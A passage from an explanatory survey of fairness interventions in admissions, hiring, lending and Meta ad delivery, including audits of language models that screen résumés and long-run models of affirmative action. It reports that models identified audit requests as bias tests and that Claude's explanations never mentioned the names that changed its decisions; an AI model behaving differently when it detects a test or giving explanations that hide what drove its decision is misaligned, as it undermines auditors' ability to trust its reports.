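Lee's model predicts the university's own choices. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) reports an older simulation that predicts college grades instead, which allows a cleaner test of whether race improves the forecast. It compares three algorithms. One ignores race. A second adjusts the high-school data beforehand so that Black and White students have the same averages, and a third uses race directly. With each of them, admitting more Black students raises the share of admitted students whose grades fall below 2.75. When that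 share is held at 14%, the results are:

| Algorithm | Change to the graph | Black share of admitted students |
|---|---|---|
| Race-blind | Deletes the edge | 7% |
| Adjusted data | Blocks indirect paths, on average | 11% |
| Race-aware | Keeps the edge | 19% |

The race-aware algorithm does best because the same high-school record can predict different grades for different groups. The race-blind algorithm placed some students in the second-riskiest tenth when they belonged in the safest tenth, as the race-aware algorithm correctly predicted. Equalizing the group averages shifts a whole group together, so it does little for a strong student whom the model has ranked below weaker members of the same group. Here an edge from race to the score corrects an error in prediction, and the college gets more diversity without an increase in low grades.

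A college that may not consider race can still change the weight it gives to other factors. *The Academic Consequences of Affirmative Action Bans Combined with Diversity Targets* examines the University of California, Los Angeles, which adopted a holistic review in 2006 after protests over low minority enrolment, while a ban on racial preference was in force. The minority share of admitted students rose by about three percentage points. Most of the change in admissions was within racial groups, where admission rates fell for applicants with high SAT scores and with low family income and parental education. The university had to change many decisions to raise the minority share, and some of the applicants who lost out were people an affirmative action policy might have been meant to help.

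### A bonus for being hard to predict

Employers learn how good an applicant is only if they interview or hire that person. A model trained on past hires therefore has the most data on the kinds of people the firm already chooses. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, built two résumé-screening models on data from a Fortune 500 company recruiting for consulting, financial analysis and data science. The first estimates the chance that an applicant, if interviewed, would get and accept an offer, and selects the applicants with the highest chance. The second ranks applicants by an upper confidence bound, which is the highest estimate reasonably consistent with the data.

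Suppose one applicant has an estimated 20% chance of being hired, with an uncertainty margin of 4 points, and another has a 17% chance, with a margin of 9. The standard model selects the first for an interview. The second model adds the margin to the estimate as a bonus, so it compares 24 with 26 and selects the other applicant. The interview result goes into the training data, which shrinks the margin, and therefore the bonus, for similar applicants.

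| Selector | Black and Hispanic share of interviewees | Interviewees eventually hired |
|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Standard model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Model with uncertainty bonus | 24.3% | 27% |

The bonus model yields 17 more hires per 100 interviews than the recruiters and more than doubles the Black and Hispanic share, but it yields five fewer hires per 100 than the standard model. Li and colleagues conclude that diversity need not reduce quality, which is true relative to the firm's existing practice but less clearly true relative to the standard model.

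The hiring rates are estimates, because nobody knows how applicants who were not interviewed would have done. Li's team inferred their results from similar applicants who were interviewed. This works if recruiters saw nothing important that was missing from the data, and the recruiters did work from largely the same résumés. The firm also assigned applicants at random to screeners, some stricter than others, which gave the team a second check. Applicants passed by strict screeners did no better later than those passed by lenient ones, so the recruiters do not seem to have been spotting hidden talent. Among borderline applicants, those whom the bonus model scored highly were more likely to be hired and more likely to be Black or Hispanic.

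The results have two limits. The team measured success by whether the firm's own interviewers hired a candidate, so the measure includes any bias they had. Job ratings and promotions would be better evidence but exist for only a small group, though they agreed more with the models than with a model built to imitate the recruiters. The team also simulated the second model on past data, so it could learn only from people the recruiters had interviewed.

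The uncertainty bonus is hard to describe in terms of edges and paths. The main version includes race, ethnicity and gender among its inputs, so there is an arrow from A to D, but no designer chose its sign. The bonus favours whichever group the model has little data on, and a White applicant with an unusual career would gain from it too. When Li's team hid race, ethnicity and gender from the models, the models still selected more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters did. The blinded bonus model differed from the unblinded one mainly in picking more Asian and fewer White applicants. The team also tried adding fixed quotas for each group to the standard model, which is a straightforward case of a reversed edge, and the bonus model chose better candidates than the quota version did.

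### Reordering a list that recruiters read

LinkedIn's search tool for recruiters returns a ranked list and leaves the choice to a person. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (2019) describes how LinkedIn reordered these lists after the model had scored the candidates. One method, Det-Greedy, fills the list from the top and takes the best remaining candidate unless a group is about to fall below its target share. If the target for women is 40% and the six best scores all belong to men, the highest-scoring woman moves up to third place and the next to fifth. When a group would otherwise fall short, two people with equal scores can be ranked differently because of their group, so the method has a reversed edge in those cases.

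In LinkedIn's online experiment, the number of searches with representative results nearly tripled, with no statistically significant change in business metrics. The company then extended the method to all users of its recruiter tool worldwide. Business metrics record how recruiters use the product and give little information about how well the people hired perform.

Whether reordering a list of candidates changes who gets the job depends on the employer reading it. Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, examined how employers' gender biases interact with rankings on online hiring platforms. Fairer rankings generally raised the selection rates of underrepresented candidates, but the effect depended heavily on the type of job and the candidates' profiles. In a causal graph, the employer's bias is a second path from the protected attribute A to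 the final choice, separate from the path through the ranking. A designer who controls only the ranking therefore cannot be sure of A's total effect on who is chosen.

### Lenders that look for a different model

US lenders that want to narrow a gap in approvals seldom consider adding points to some applicants' scores. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids discrimination by race, sex, age and other characteristics in any part of a credit transaction, and many lenders think this bars them from using data on these characteristics to build models. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about what lenders do instead.

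Analysts usually start by reviewing the model's inputs and removing protected characteristics and obvious proxies for them. Some firms keep red, yellow and green lists of variables. For the riskiest models, such as those that approve or price loans, a separate team then compares results across groups. Lenders mostly do not record race, so the team estimates it from surnames and addresses. If the gap between groups is large, the team searches for a model that performs about as well with a smaller gap, which the industry calls a less discriminatory algorithm.

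Most firms do this by removing one input at a time and retraining. A few build thousands of candidate models with different inputs and settings, and choose the fairest of those that perform within 1 or 2% of the best. Suppose the first model approves 75% of one group and 60% of the other, a ratio of 0.80. Another model, which ranks borrowers 1% less accurately, approves 74% and 66%, a ratio of 0.89. A firm with a 2% tolerance can adopt the second model, but several firms in the study tolerated no loss and so would keep the first. One vendor described modellers who treated a difference of a millionth in a standard accuracy measure as meaningful. Another pointed out that the same firms let a model's performance fall by 2.5 or 5% as it ages before they retrain it.

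This procedure deletes the direct edge and, by dropping inputs, weakens some indirect paths. No borrower's score depends on race, but race data are used to help choose the model that scores everybody, and lawyers at some firms worry that this comes too close to using race. Many firms therefore bar the modellers from seeing the test results. One engineer said that modellers would be told to change the model without learning what was wrong with it. Another firm lets modellers run an automatic bias estimate but limits the number of runs, so that they cannot infer the demographic data by trial and error.

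Some firms do not search thoroughly. One lawyer's firm often skips the statistical tests if a model uses ordinary credit data, because it is confident it could justify the result as common practice. Another accepts a gap if the predicted default rates match each group's past default rates, but this test preserves any injustice that produced those rates. Executives may also overrule the fair-lending team and accept the legal risk.

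Black and colleagues measured none of the resulting gaps, so their study cannot show how many loans the searches add. They also interviewed nobody from the smaller lenders. The people in the industry they did interview said that they test because examiners come to check. Since the interviews, the federal consumer finance regulator has removed disparate-impact liability from its credit rule.

### Meta's adjusted bids

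The same problem can arise earlier, in advertising, because people cannot apply for a flat or a job they never hear of. The US government sued Meta, the owner of Facebook, in June 2022. According to the Justice Department's case page on *United States v. Meta Platforms*, the complaint alleged that the software used to choose who saw housing ads relied in part on protected characteristics. In the settlement, Meta paid a $115,054 penalty, stopped offering one of its audience-building tools for housing ads and agreed to build a Variance Reduction System.

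A user's group can matter at two stages. The first is targeting, where the advertiser chooses who may see the ad. According to Meta's *Ads and Commerce* documentation, housing, employment and financial ads are set to all genders, and their age range is generally fixed at 18 to 65 and over, which removes the causal edge at that stage. The second is delivery, where Meta's software picks which eligible users see the ad. Delivery can be lopsided even when the targeting is neutral, and the new system works at this stage.

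Each time a user could see an ad, Meta holds an auction. An ad's total value is its bid multiplied by the estimated chance that the user will act on it, plus a score for the ad's quality. An ad with a bid of 10, a chance of 2% and a quality score of 0.05 has a total of 0.25 and loses to a rival with a total of 0.27. The Variance Reduction System changes the bid. If the system multiplies it by 1.2, the bid rises to 12 and the total to 0.29, so the ad wins.

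The system raises or lowers bids to bring the actual audience closer to the eligible one. Meta measures the gap as "variance", which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each group's shares of the two audiences. If the eligible audience is 50% male and the ad's views are 40% male, the variance is 10%, because a tenth of the views would have to move from women to men. For housing ads with at least 1,000 views, the settlement required variance to be no more than 10% in 91.7% of ads for gender and in 81% for estimated race.

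The part of the system that sets the bids does not receive any individual's race or gender. It receives a numerical summary of the user and the latest variance measurement, and learns which adjustment reduces the variance. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) observes that if this succeeds, the effect is the same as if the system had used the attributes directly. In the causal graph, A influences the bid through the summary, in the direction that opposes the current imbalance. The adjustment does not necessarily favour a disadvantaged group. For example, if an ad has been going mostly to Black women, the system shows it to fewer of them.

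Meta's engineers reported significant reductions in variance in simulations and live experiments in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Imana, Shen and colleagues later tested the system independently in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025). Because they could not run housing ads without declaring them, they ran ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial service twice each, once with a false housing label to switch the system on. They ran 36 such pairs. Each ad had a budget of $20 for one day and an audience balanced by race and gender, drawn from North Carolina's voter records.

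Without the system, the variance by race was above 10% in all 18 pairs that tested it. With the system, it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15 of them. There was less to correct for gender, since the variance was already under 5% in 15 of 18 cases. On average, ads run with the system reached 9.8% fewer people and cost 12% more per thousand people reached. In four of six tests with the hair product, the system narrowed the gap by showing the ad less to both groups being compared.

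Outsiders cannot see the eligible shares that Meta uses, so Imana's team estimated them from the average delivery of the ads with the system switched on. This makes the system look somewhat closer to its target than an independent baseline might, but it does not affect the figures on reach and cost.

Meta had voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, where it had much less effect. The hair ad's audience was 60–65% Black with no label, 55–60% Black when the ad was labelled as a job or credit ad, and 43–44% Black when it was labelled as a housing ad.

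Imana and colleagues also found gaps in the settlement's terms. The settlement counts views instead of people, so showing an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfect balance. It also counts ads equally whatever their size. In a sample of political ads, the race target would permit leaving out the largest 19%, which received 79% of all views, though nobody has shown that Meta did this.

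The Justice Department announced in 2023 that court oversight would run through 27 June 2026. A month after that date, Meta's *Introducing Graph API v26 and Marketing API v26* (2026) still set special rules for housing, employment and financial ads. Those rules cover which audiences advertisers can choose and do not show whether Meta still adjusts the bids.

### Why the costs differ

| Test | Change to the graph | Effect on representation | Cost or gain |
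|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Deletes a reversed edge | Minority share of top pool falls from 53% to 20% | Test percentile rises by 0.8 |
| *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* | Keeps the edge instead of deleting it | Black share of admitted students rises from 7% to 19% | None in low grades, which the comparison holds fixed |
| Li and colleagues | Neither; rewards uncertainty | Black and Hispanic share rises from 9.4% to 24.3% | Hiring rate rises from 10% to 27%, against 32% for the standard model |
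| LinkedIn | Reverses an edge where a group falls short | Representative searches nearly triple | No significant change in business metrics |
| Black and colleagues | Deletes the edge, weakens indirect paths | Not measured | Firms accept a loss of 0 to 2% |
| Imana and colleagues | Offsets the imbalance through a stand-in for the attribute | Variance by race falls below 10% | Reach falls 9.8%, cost rises 12% |

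The last column mixes test scores, hires and advertising money, so the rows cannot be ranked against each other. The ten-point admissions example shows what ought to drive the differences. Let a third of the applicants again belong to the disadvantaged group, with the same spread of scores as before. A bonus that gives the two groups equal selection rates changes the average preparation of the people selected as follows:

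| Share selected | Gap in average scores | Source of the gap | Change in average preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | Preparation | −0.9 |
| 20% | 10 | Preparation | −1.3 |
| 5% | 10 | Preparation | −1.7 |
| 20% | 5 | Preparation | −0.4 |
| 20% | 10 | Biased test | +1.1 |

When the score gap between groups reflects a real difference in preparation, equalizing selection rates lowers the average preparation of those selected. The loss is larger when selection is stricter, because fewer members of the less prepared group clear a high cut-off without a bonus, so more candidates must be swapped. Halving the gap cuts the loss to about a quarter, since fewer swaps are needed and each one loses less. If the gap comes from a biased test, the bonus improves the selection.

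The simulation that predicted college grades resembles the last row, since race-blind predictions misjudged some students badly and using race corrected the error. Li's result owes more to the weakness of the recruiters, whose preferences among the applicants they interviewed had almost no relation to who was eventually hired. Either model would have outperformed them. The five hires per 100 that separate the two models are what the firm gives up by interviewing people it knows little about, though it may regain some of them as it learns.

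Lee's full model has only a slightly lower average test score than the race-free model, even though it puts a fifth of the applicants in its top pool and prefers one group by far more than equal rates would need. The loss is small partly because the race-free model does not rank people by test scores alone either. It imitates admissions officers who also weighed essays, activities and background. A ranking on scores alone might have raised the average further but included fewer of the people the university later admitted or waitlisted. The simplest baseline sorted applicants by mathematics courses and then test scores, and 37% of its pool was admitted or waitlisted, against 47% for the full model.

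The lenders give up little because they choose only among models that perform almost equally well, but this also limits how much of the gap they can close. Meta's costs come from the auction. Imana and colleagues tried splitting an ad's budget instead of adjusting the bids, and this reached more people in every group for less money than Meta's system did. At least part of the 12% was therefore due to Meta's design, and advertisers paid it without being told.

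## Audits of language models that screen applicants

In most of the systems tested so far, somebody decided to correct a gap, but a general-purpose language model that reads résumés can favour a group without being told to. Researchers look for such preferences with correspondence experiments, which labour economists developed to study human employers. They give a model copies of the same application that differ only in the applicant's name or pronouns, and compare its answers.

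### What swapping a name measures

The swap measures only the direct effect of the perceived attribute on the decision. It cannot detect indirect effects, because every copy has the same school, career gap and wording. A model that penalizes a three-year break to raise children will penalize both copies equally, although more women than men take such breaks. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues point out in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* that software that deleted every name before scoring would pass a name-swap audit but could still penalize a group through other clues. Wording is one such clue. *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations* cites evidence that employers infer gender from résumés without names.

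Yu and colleagues add that inserting names into existing résumés breaks the links between group, schooling and address, so such data cannot show how much schooling and address each contribute to a gap between groups. They built résumés from US population statistics to preserve these links. Because names also suggest social class, *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that make hiring, lending and medical triage decisions, calls its name lists a deliberately coarse proxy.

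### Gaps in both directions

Gaebler's team started with 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, including transcripts of recorded interview answers. They made eight versions of each, covering both sexes and four racial groups, and had models rate them from 1 to 5. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), Jiafu An and colleagues randomly assigned names to résumés and had a GPT model score them from 0 to 100. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (2026), Rozado showed models two CVs for the same occupation, one under a man's name and one under a woman's, and asked which was better. He then swapped the names and asked again.

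*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) added details of real companies to the prompt. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) copied a field experiment on large US employers and asked models to answer yes or no to a phone interview. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) asked models for a salary estimate. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five newer models: Kimi K3, Qwen3.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.

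| Audit | Models | Applications | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaebler and colleagues | 8 | 801, in eight versions | Women and minority applicants rated moderately higher |
| *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* | A GPT model | About 361,000 | Women scored higher, Black men lower, by 1–2% |
| Rozado | 22 | 700 pairs per model, each shown twice | Women chosen 56.9% of the time |
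| Karvonen and Marks | 8 | 111 IT résumés | Interview rates up to 12 points higher for Black and female applicants |
| Gao and colleagues | 14 | 24,024 Black–White pairs per model | GPT-3.5: 2.1 points towards White names, 1.9 towards men. Later models: no gap, or up to 3.0 points towards Black names and 5.8 towards women |
| Keita and colleagues | 5 | 2,484, in twelve versions | Salary estimates 1.0–2.8% higher for men |
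| Vohra and Ravikiran | 5 | 480 for hiring | No gap that survives correction for the number of tests |

Other researchers found a disadvantage for women or for Black men. In *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, Wilson and Caliskan (2025) simulated software that searches a pool of résumés and found that some systems discriminated significantly, especially against Black men. *Are Open Source Hiring Bots Biased Toward Men?* reports that, in a study of 332,044 Indian job advertisements, mid-sized open models chose women for callbacks less often than equally qualified men, particularly for better-paid jobs. In *AgentFairBench*, by contrast, only four of 34 comparisons remained significant after correction.

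### Why the results differ

Keita and colleagues' male and female versions differed in wording as well as names. The male version might describe a "technical lead" and the female version a "people manager", since people often describe men and women in such terms. To separate the two effects, the team tested every combination of names and wording on 300 résumés. Male-typical wording raised the salary estimate in all four models. When the model played an ordinary recruiter, a man's name, title and pronouns raised the estimate by 1.2 to 1.5% in three models but had no detectable effect in GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini was also among the models that chose women more often in Rozado's test. Its higher pay estimates for men therefore seem to come from the wording, an indirect path, and do not contradict its preference for women's names.

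Gao and colleagues emphasize the age of the model, because only GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured White and male names. GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, favoured Black names by 0.6 points, and GPT-5.4-mini, from 2026, showed no gap. But GPT-3.5 is the only early model in this trend, and Gaebler's team found that it favoured women and minority applicants about as much as the other models did. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* mentions two résumé audits of the same GPT-3.5 version. One found extensive racial and gender bias, and the other found none. Differences between tasks can therefore matter as much as differences between models.

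When the models Rozado tested rated the same CVs one at a time, women's advantage shrank to 0.09 standard deviations and was not significant in any single model. If scores follow a bell curve, women would win about 53% of comparisons with a gap of that size, so asking the models to choose between CVs seems to have increased the preference for women. The order of the CVs had an even larger effect, with the models picking the first one 63.5% of the time.

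Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether models favour minorities when rating but penalize them when ranking, as an earlier study of charitable aid had reported. They found no such reversal in hiring, lending or triage. Black names received 0.047 points more on a five-point scale, a difference that was not statistically significant after correction. The researchers also tested their method on planted disparities of known size, and it reliably detected large ones but not ones as small as the effects in dispute.

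Vohra and Ravikiran's result may also be compatible with Gao's finding that Qwen3.5 favoured Black names by one point. They averaged over five models, so a one-point gap in one of them would move the average by only 0.2 points, too little for their test to distinguish from zero.

Realistic detail in a prompt can create a racial gap that a simple prompt does not. In Karvonen and Marks's simple setting, four open models had racial gaps below two points. After they added a company's name, location and description of its culture, the gap in Mistral Small reached 11 points. With Meta's description, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gap disappeared when the models had to give reasons before answering, and returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10%. Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts, so their result does not rule out a gap when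 newer models screen applicants for a real company.

Models can also identify a request as a test of bias. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank identical applications, the models always ranked them equally. Asked afterwards what the request was for, they usually said it was a test of fairness or bias. The researchers therefore hid the comparison among applications of varying quality, and the models then identified the request as a fairness test only 2% of the time.

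Some audits compare named résumés with nameless ones, which can reveal that a model scoring two groups equally marks both down for having a recognizable name. In *FAIRE* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 scored every version altered to signal a race below the original résumé. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) found some models that penalized named résumés and others that rewarded them.

### Is an unchosen preference affirmative action?

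A model that favours Black or female applicants has the same positive edge from A to D as an affirmative action policy. But a name-swap audit does not show that anyone intended to help the group, or that the group faces a disadvantage to offset. Under Zhang and Bareinboim's definition, a narrowly tailored preference must be no larger than the gap it might offset, and checking this requires an estimate of the indirect effects.

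The gaps also fit poorly with a corrective policy. In Rozado's test, the models chose women more often in occupations where women already held a larger share of the jobs (a correlation of 0.48). A policy to offset underrepresentation would favor women more where they held a smaller share. The gaps also depended on whether the prompt included a company's description of its culture, and a corrective policy would not.

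The preference could still be a side effect of developers' efforts to remove bias. After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers train it further, in a stage called post-training, to give the answers they want and avoid prejudiced ones. In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), the published version of their study, Gaebler's team suggest that efforts to correct bias at this stage caused the gaps. Gao and colleagues favour the same explanation, partly because models that prefer Black names also tend to prefer women.

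This is a hypothesis, because neither team compared the same model before and after post-training. The Indian study attributed a bias against women to post-training and to gender patterns in the training data. Karvonen and Marks tested another possible cause by deleting the diversity language from Meta's description of itself, but the gap remained about as large. Rozado leaves open whether the cause is the original training text, post-training or something else.

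"Unintended bias" is therefore the more accurate description of what the audits have found. But an employer who measures a model's preference for women and keeps the model because of it has adopted that preference as a policy. Whether an employer is liable for a gap that nobody chose is a separate legal question.

### Instructions, hidden names and edits inside the model

The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks tried four such instructions, one of which explicitly forbade discrimination either for or against disadvantaged groups. All four worked in simple prompts, but the gaps of up to 12 points arose with these instructions in place. Gaebler's team told GPT-3.5 to follow the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, but the gaps persisted. Keita's team had models play a senior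 expert with fairness training. The pay gap narrowed in three models and widened in two.

Reading the model's explanations does not reveal that an applicant's name affected the decision. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name changed, and none of the explanations mentioned race or sex. In one case, the model treated a military career as transferable experience for a Black woman and as a weakness for a White man with the same résumé.

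Hiding names removes their direct effect, but the replacement labels can introduce bias. When Rozado called every man "Candidate A" and every woman "Candidate B", the models chose A 52.3% of the time. Alternating the labels produced parity. On real applications, Gaebler's team found that removing names and pronouns barely changed group differences in pass rates, and the models could still infer race and sex accurately. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites similar inferences from de-identified résumés by nine open models. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymous résumés, and models favoured applicants linked to historically Black colleges over those linked to Georgetown or Emory.

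Karvonen and Marks's own remedy changes the numbers a model computes as it reads, called activations. It works in four steps:

1. Run the model on short texts that signal one group or the other, and average the activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction that tracks perceived race or sex.
3. Find the midpoint between the two groups along that direction.
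4. When the model reads a real application, move its activations to that midpoint and leave everything else alone.

For example, if White-sounding names average 4 along the direction and Black-sounding names average 10, the program sets every application to 7. The researchers did this for race and sex together, at every layer of the model. The gaps usually fell below one point and always below 2.5 points, even for the college cue, and even though the directions came from short invented scenarios rather than résumés. An earlier attempt by other researchers removed only about half of the bias and worked poorly when the prompt changed.

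The edit has side effects. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small and 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, but by 1.1 and 3.7 for two Gemma-3 models. With realistic prompts, the smaller Gemma-3 model also accepted 67.0% of applicants after the edit, up from 53.5%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such shifts mainly to the removal of bias. But if the gap between groups was 12 points before the edit, the favoured group's rate would have been only about 60%, so the edit seems to have made this model more lenient overall.

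The method also requires access to the model's internals, which an employer who rents a commercial model over the internet normally lacks. It blocks the causal paths from perceived race and sex inside the model but leaves differences in schooling and experience unchanged. An employer who wants to offset those differences would have to deliberately add a correction.

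## Long-run effects: feedback, bans and quotas

The tests described so far mostly cover a single round of decisions. Over several years, selection can change the applicants. People decide how hard to prepare partly based on their chances, a loan default can ruin a credit record, and a student who attends a different university may end up with a different degree and salary. In the five-variable graph, these effects add arrows from the decision D and the outcome Y back to preparation W. Theorists disagree about whether the effects are positive or negative, and so about whether a preference eventually removes the need for it.

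### How a preference can end or entrench a stereotype

Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, describe a labour market with two groups of workers who are equally able to train for a better job. Employers see each worker's group and a test result, but not whether the worker has trained. A negative stereotype is a belief that one group trains less often. This belief can persist because employers make it true by acting on it.

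The following example uses values from the range that Coate and Loury give:

- A trained worker passes the test 70% of the time and otherwise gets an unclear result. An untrained worker fails 80% of the time and otherwise gets an unclear result.
- The better job is worth 0.7 to every worker. The cost of training varies evenly between 0 and 1.
- An employer gains 2 by giving the better job to a trained worker and loses 3 by giving it to an untrained one.

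With these numbers, employers benefit from promoting workers with unclear results only if at least half of the group has trained. If employers promote them, training raises a worker's chance of the job from 20% to 100%. That gain is worth 0.56, so the 56% of workers whose training costs are lower will train, which is enough for employers to benefit from promoting those with unclear results. If employers promote only those who pass, training raises the chance from zero to 70%. That gain is worth 0.49, so only 49% train, and employers do better to keep promoting only those who pass.

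Employers can therefore be lenient with the majority and strict with the minority, and their experience will confirm both policies. About 65% of the majority get the better job, compared with 34% of the minority. No employer can change this alone, because workers decide whether to train before they know which employer they will meet.

Now suppose that the minority is 5% of the workforce and the government requires equal promotion rates. The market adjusts as follows:

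1. Employers could promote fewer majority workers or more minority workers. They choose the latter because it affects far fewer people.
2. Promoting every minority worker with an unclear result is not enough to reach 65%, so employers also promote some who failed.
3. Failing the test no longer rules out promotion, so training is worth less and fewer minority workers train.
4. Employers then have to promote even more workers who failed. The process settles when 44% of the minority train and employers promote about a fifth of those who fail.

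The promotion rates are now equal, but the gap in training has grown from 7 to 12 percentage points. Coate and Loury call this a patronizing equilibrium. If the government withdrew the rule, employers would become strict again, because fewer than half of the minority would have trained.

A better outcome is also possible, in which 56% of both groups train and the rule becomes unnecessary. It is unstable in this example, because the market moves away from it if employers start with a slightly lower opinion of the minority. Coate and Loury prove that a preference must end the stereotype if lowering the standard always increases the share of workers promoted, even after accounting for its effect on training. Roughly, this holds if the test reveals little about who has trained, or if training is a poor investment for the average worker even under the best incentives. The example does not meet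 the second condition, since training costs the average worker 0.5 and can bring a gain of 0.56.

If one group faces higher training costs, for example because of worse schools, even a modest preference can widen the gap in skills while narrowing the gap in jobs. Coate and Loury think rewarding workers directly for advancing would be more reliable than making employers promote them.

Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2018), in *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, created this kind of discrimination among volunteers playing firms and workers, then subsidised firms for hiring the disfavoured group. Discrimination almost disappeared during the subsidies but largely returned afterwards. This supports Coate and Loury's warning that a preference may have to be permanent, although a game played over a few hours cannot reproduce decisions about schooling.

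### When a lenient cut-off lowers later credit scores

A preference can also harm its beneficiaries without changing anyone's incentives. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) studies this in lending. In its simulation, repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150, so a loan raises the expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds.

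A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan will lend only to people whose chance is above 80%. Borrowers between two-thirds and 80% would benefit from loans that the bank does not want to make, so a moderate preference helps them. Take ten people from the disadvantaged group whose chances of repaying are 95, 90, 85, 75, 70, 60, 50, 40, 30 and 20%:

| Number who get loans | Average change in the score of all ten |
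|---|---|
| 3 (the bank's own choice) | +15.8 |
| 5 | +18.4 |
| 7 | +13.1 |
| 9 | −1.1 |

Five loans are best for the group. Seven are worse for it than the bank's own choice, and nine leave its average score lower than at the start.

Demographic parity, which here means equal approval rates, lowers the disadvantaged group's average score when two conditions hold. First, the group's average score must fall if its members are approved at the rate the bank would choose for the other group. In the example, this happens if the bank would lend to nine in ten people in the other group. Second, the disadvantaged group must be a small enough part of the market. A bank that has to equalize rates will then approve too many people in the small group to avoid refusing many good customers in the large one. In Coate and Loury's model, employers lower standards for a small minority for the same reason.

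Liu and colleagues tested this on 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, in a market that was 18% Black and 82% White. Equal approval rates lowered the average score of Black borrowers when a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, but not when the ratio was ten to one. At the higher ratio, the bank lent so cautiously that even the equal rate stayed within the range that helped borrowers. Equalizing approval rates only among people who would repay did no harm in either case, though in theory it could in other markets.

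The danger also shrinks if the bank underestimates the group's ability to repay, because it then starts out lending the group too little. Like the biased test in the ten-point example, this underestimate strengthens the case for a preference.

The scores and repayment rates are real, but Liu's team assumed the 75-point gain for repayment and the 150-point loss for default. They also modeled only one round of lending and assumed that a refusal leaves a person's score unchanged on average. If a refused loan would have paid for a car needed to get to work, the model understates the benefit of lending.

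Liu and colleagues suggest choosing the approval rate that raises the group's scores most, while limiting how much profit the bank loses. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) develops a related method for training models. The analyst defines a measure of later harm, and the program searches for the most accurate model that keeps this measure at or below zero. Both methods require a reliable forecast of how a decision affects the person who receives it.

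### Lam's feedback loops

Lam makes the most pessimistic prediction about preferences, using diagrams that allow arrows to form loops. There are three kinds of loop:

- **Success to the successful.** A group that gets more places or loans does better, and its better record earns it more of them.
- **Limits to success.** The leading group eventually runs into some constraint, which gives the other group a chance to catch up.
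- **Shifting the burden.** A preference reduces the gap in decisions quickly but draws attention away from improving preparation. If some beneficiaries then fail, the group's record worsens and its members demand a stronger preference.

Lam's short-term results, in which a bonus closes the gap, reflect only the first loop. The results reverse in the long term, when Lam adds the other two loops. Selecting on scores alone then ends with no gap, while affirmative action ends with the disadvantaged group behind.

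Lam argues for these feedback loops without data. The diagram gives each arrow a sign but no size or speed, so it cannot establish which loop is strongest, and the long-run result depends on that. For instance, the constraint on the leading group could also narrow the gap under affirmative action. Liu's model covers Lam's example of a borrower who defaults on a loan. In that model, the harm depends on how far the bank lowers its cut-off, so the reversal is possible but not inevitable.

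### California after Proposition 209

If preferences hold their beneficiaries back, ending them should help those students. California provides a test. The University of California had practised affirmative action since 1964, and Proposition 209, which voters approved in November 1996, banned it starting with the class entering in 1998.

*Affirmative Action, Mismatch, and Economic Mobility after California's Proposition 209* (Bleemer, 2021) links the applications of all Californians who applied to the University of California as freshmen between 1994 and 2002 to college records across the country and to California wage records. It compares how outcomes changed after the ban for Black, Hispanic and Native American applicants (called minority applicants below) with how they changed for White and Asian applicants from the same high schools with similar grades and test scores. This removes any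 trend that affected all groups equally.

The preference had been large. The university combined grades and test scores into an index with a maximum of 8,000. At Berkeley in 1994 and 1995, minority applicants who scored between 6,000 and 7,100 were 80 percentage points more likely to get in than other applicants with the same score.

| Outcome | Change for minority applicants after the ban, relative to similar White and Asian applicants |
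|---|---|
| Enrolling at Berkeley, Los Angeles or San Diego | −7.6 percentage points |
| Completing a bachelor's degree, all applicants | No clear change |
| Completing a bachelor's degree, lowest quarter by index | −4.3 points |
| Completing a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics | −1.0 points |
| Completing a graduate degree | −1.3 points |
| Average yearly wages between ages 24 and 34 | About −5% |

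High-scoring minority students enrolled at less selective campuses instead of the most selective ones, displacing lower-scoring minority students into other public colleges. The figures are averages over all minority applicants, including many who would have attended the same college anyway, so the effect on those who had to attend a different one was probably much larger.

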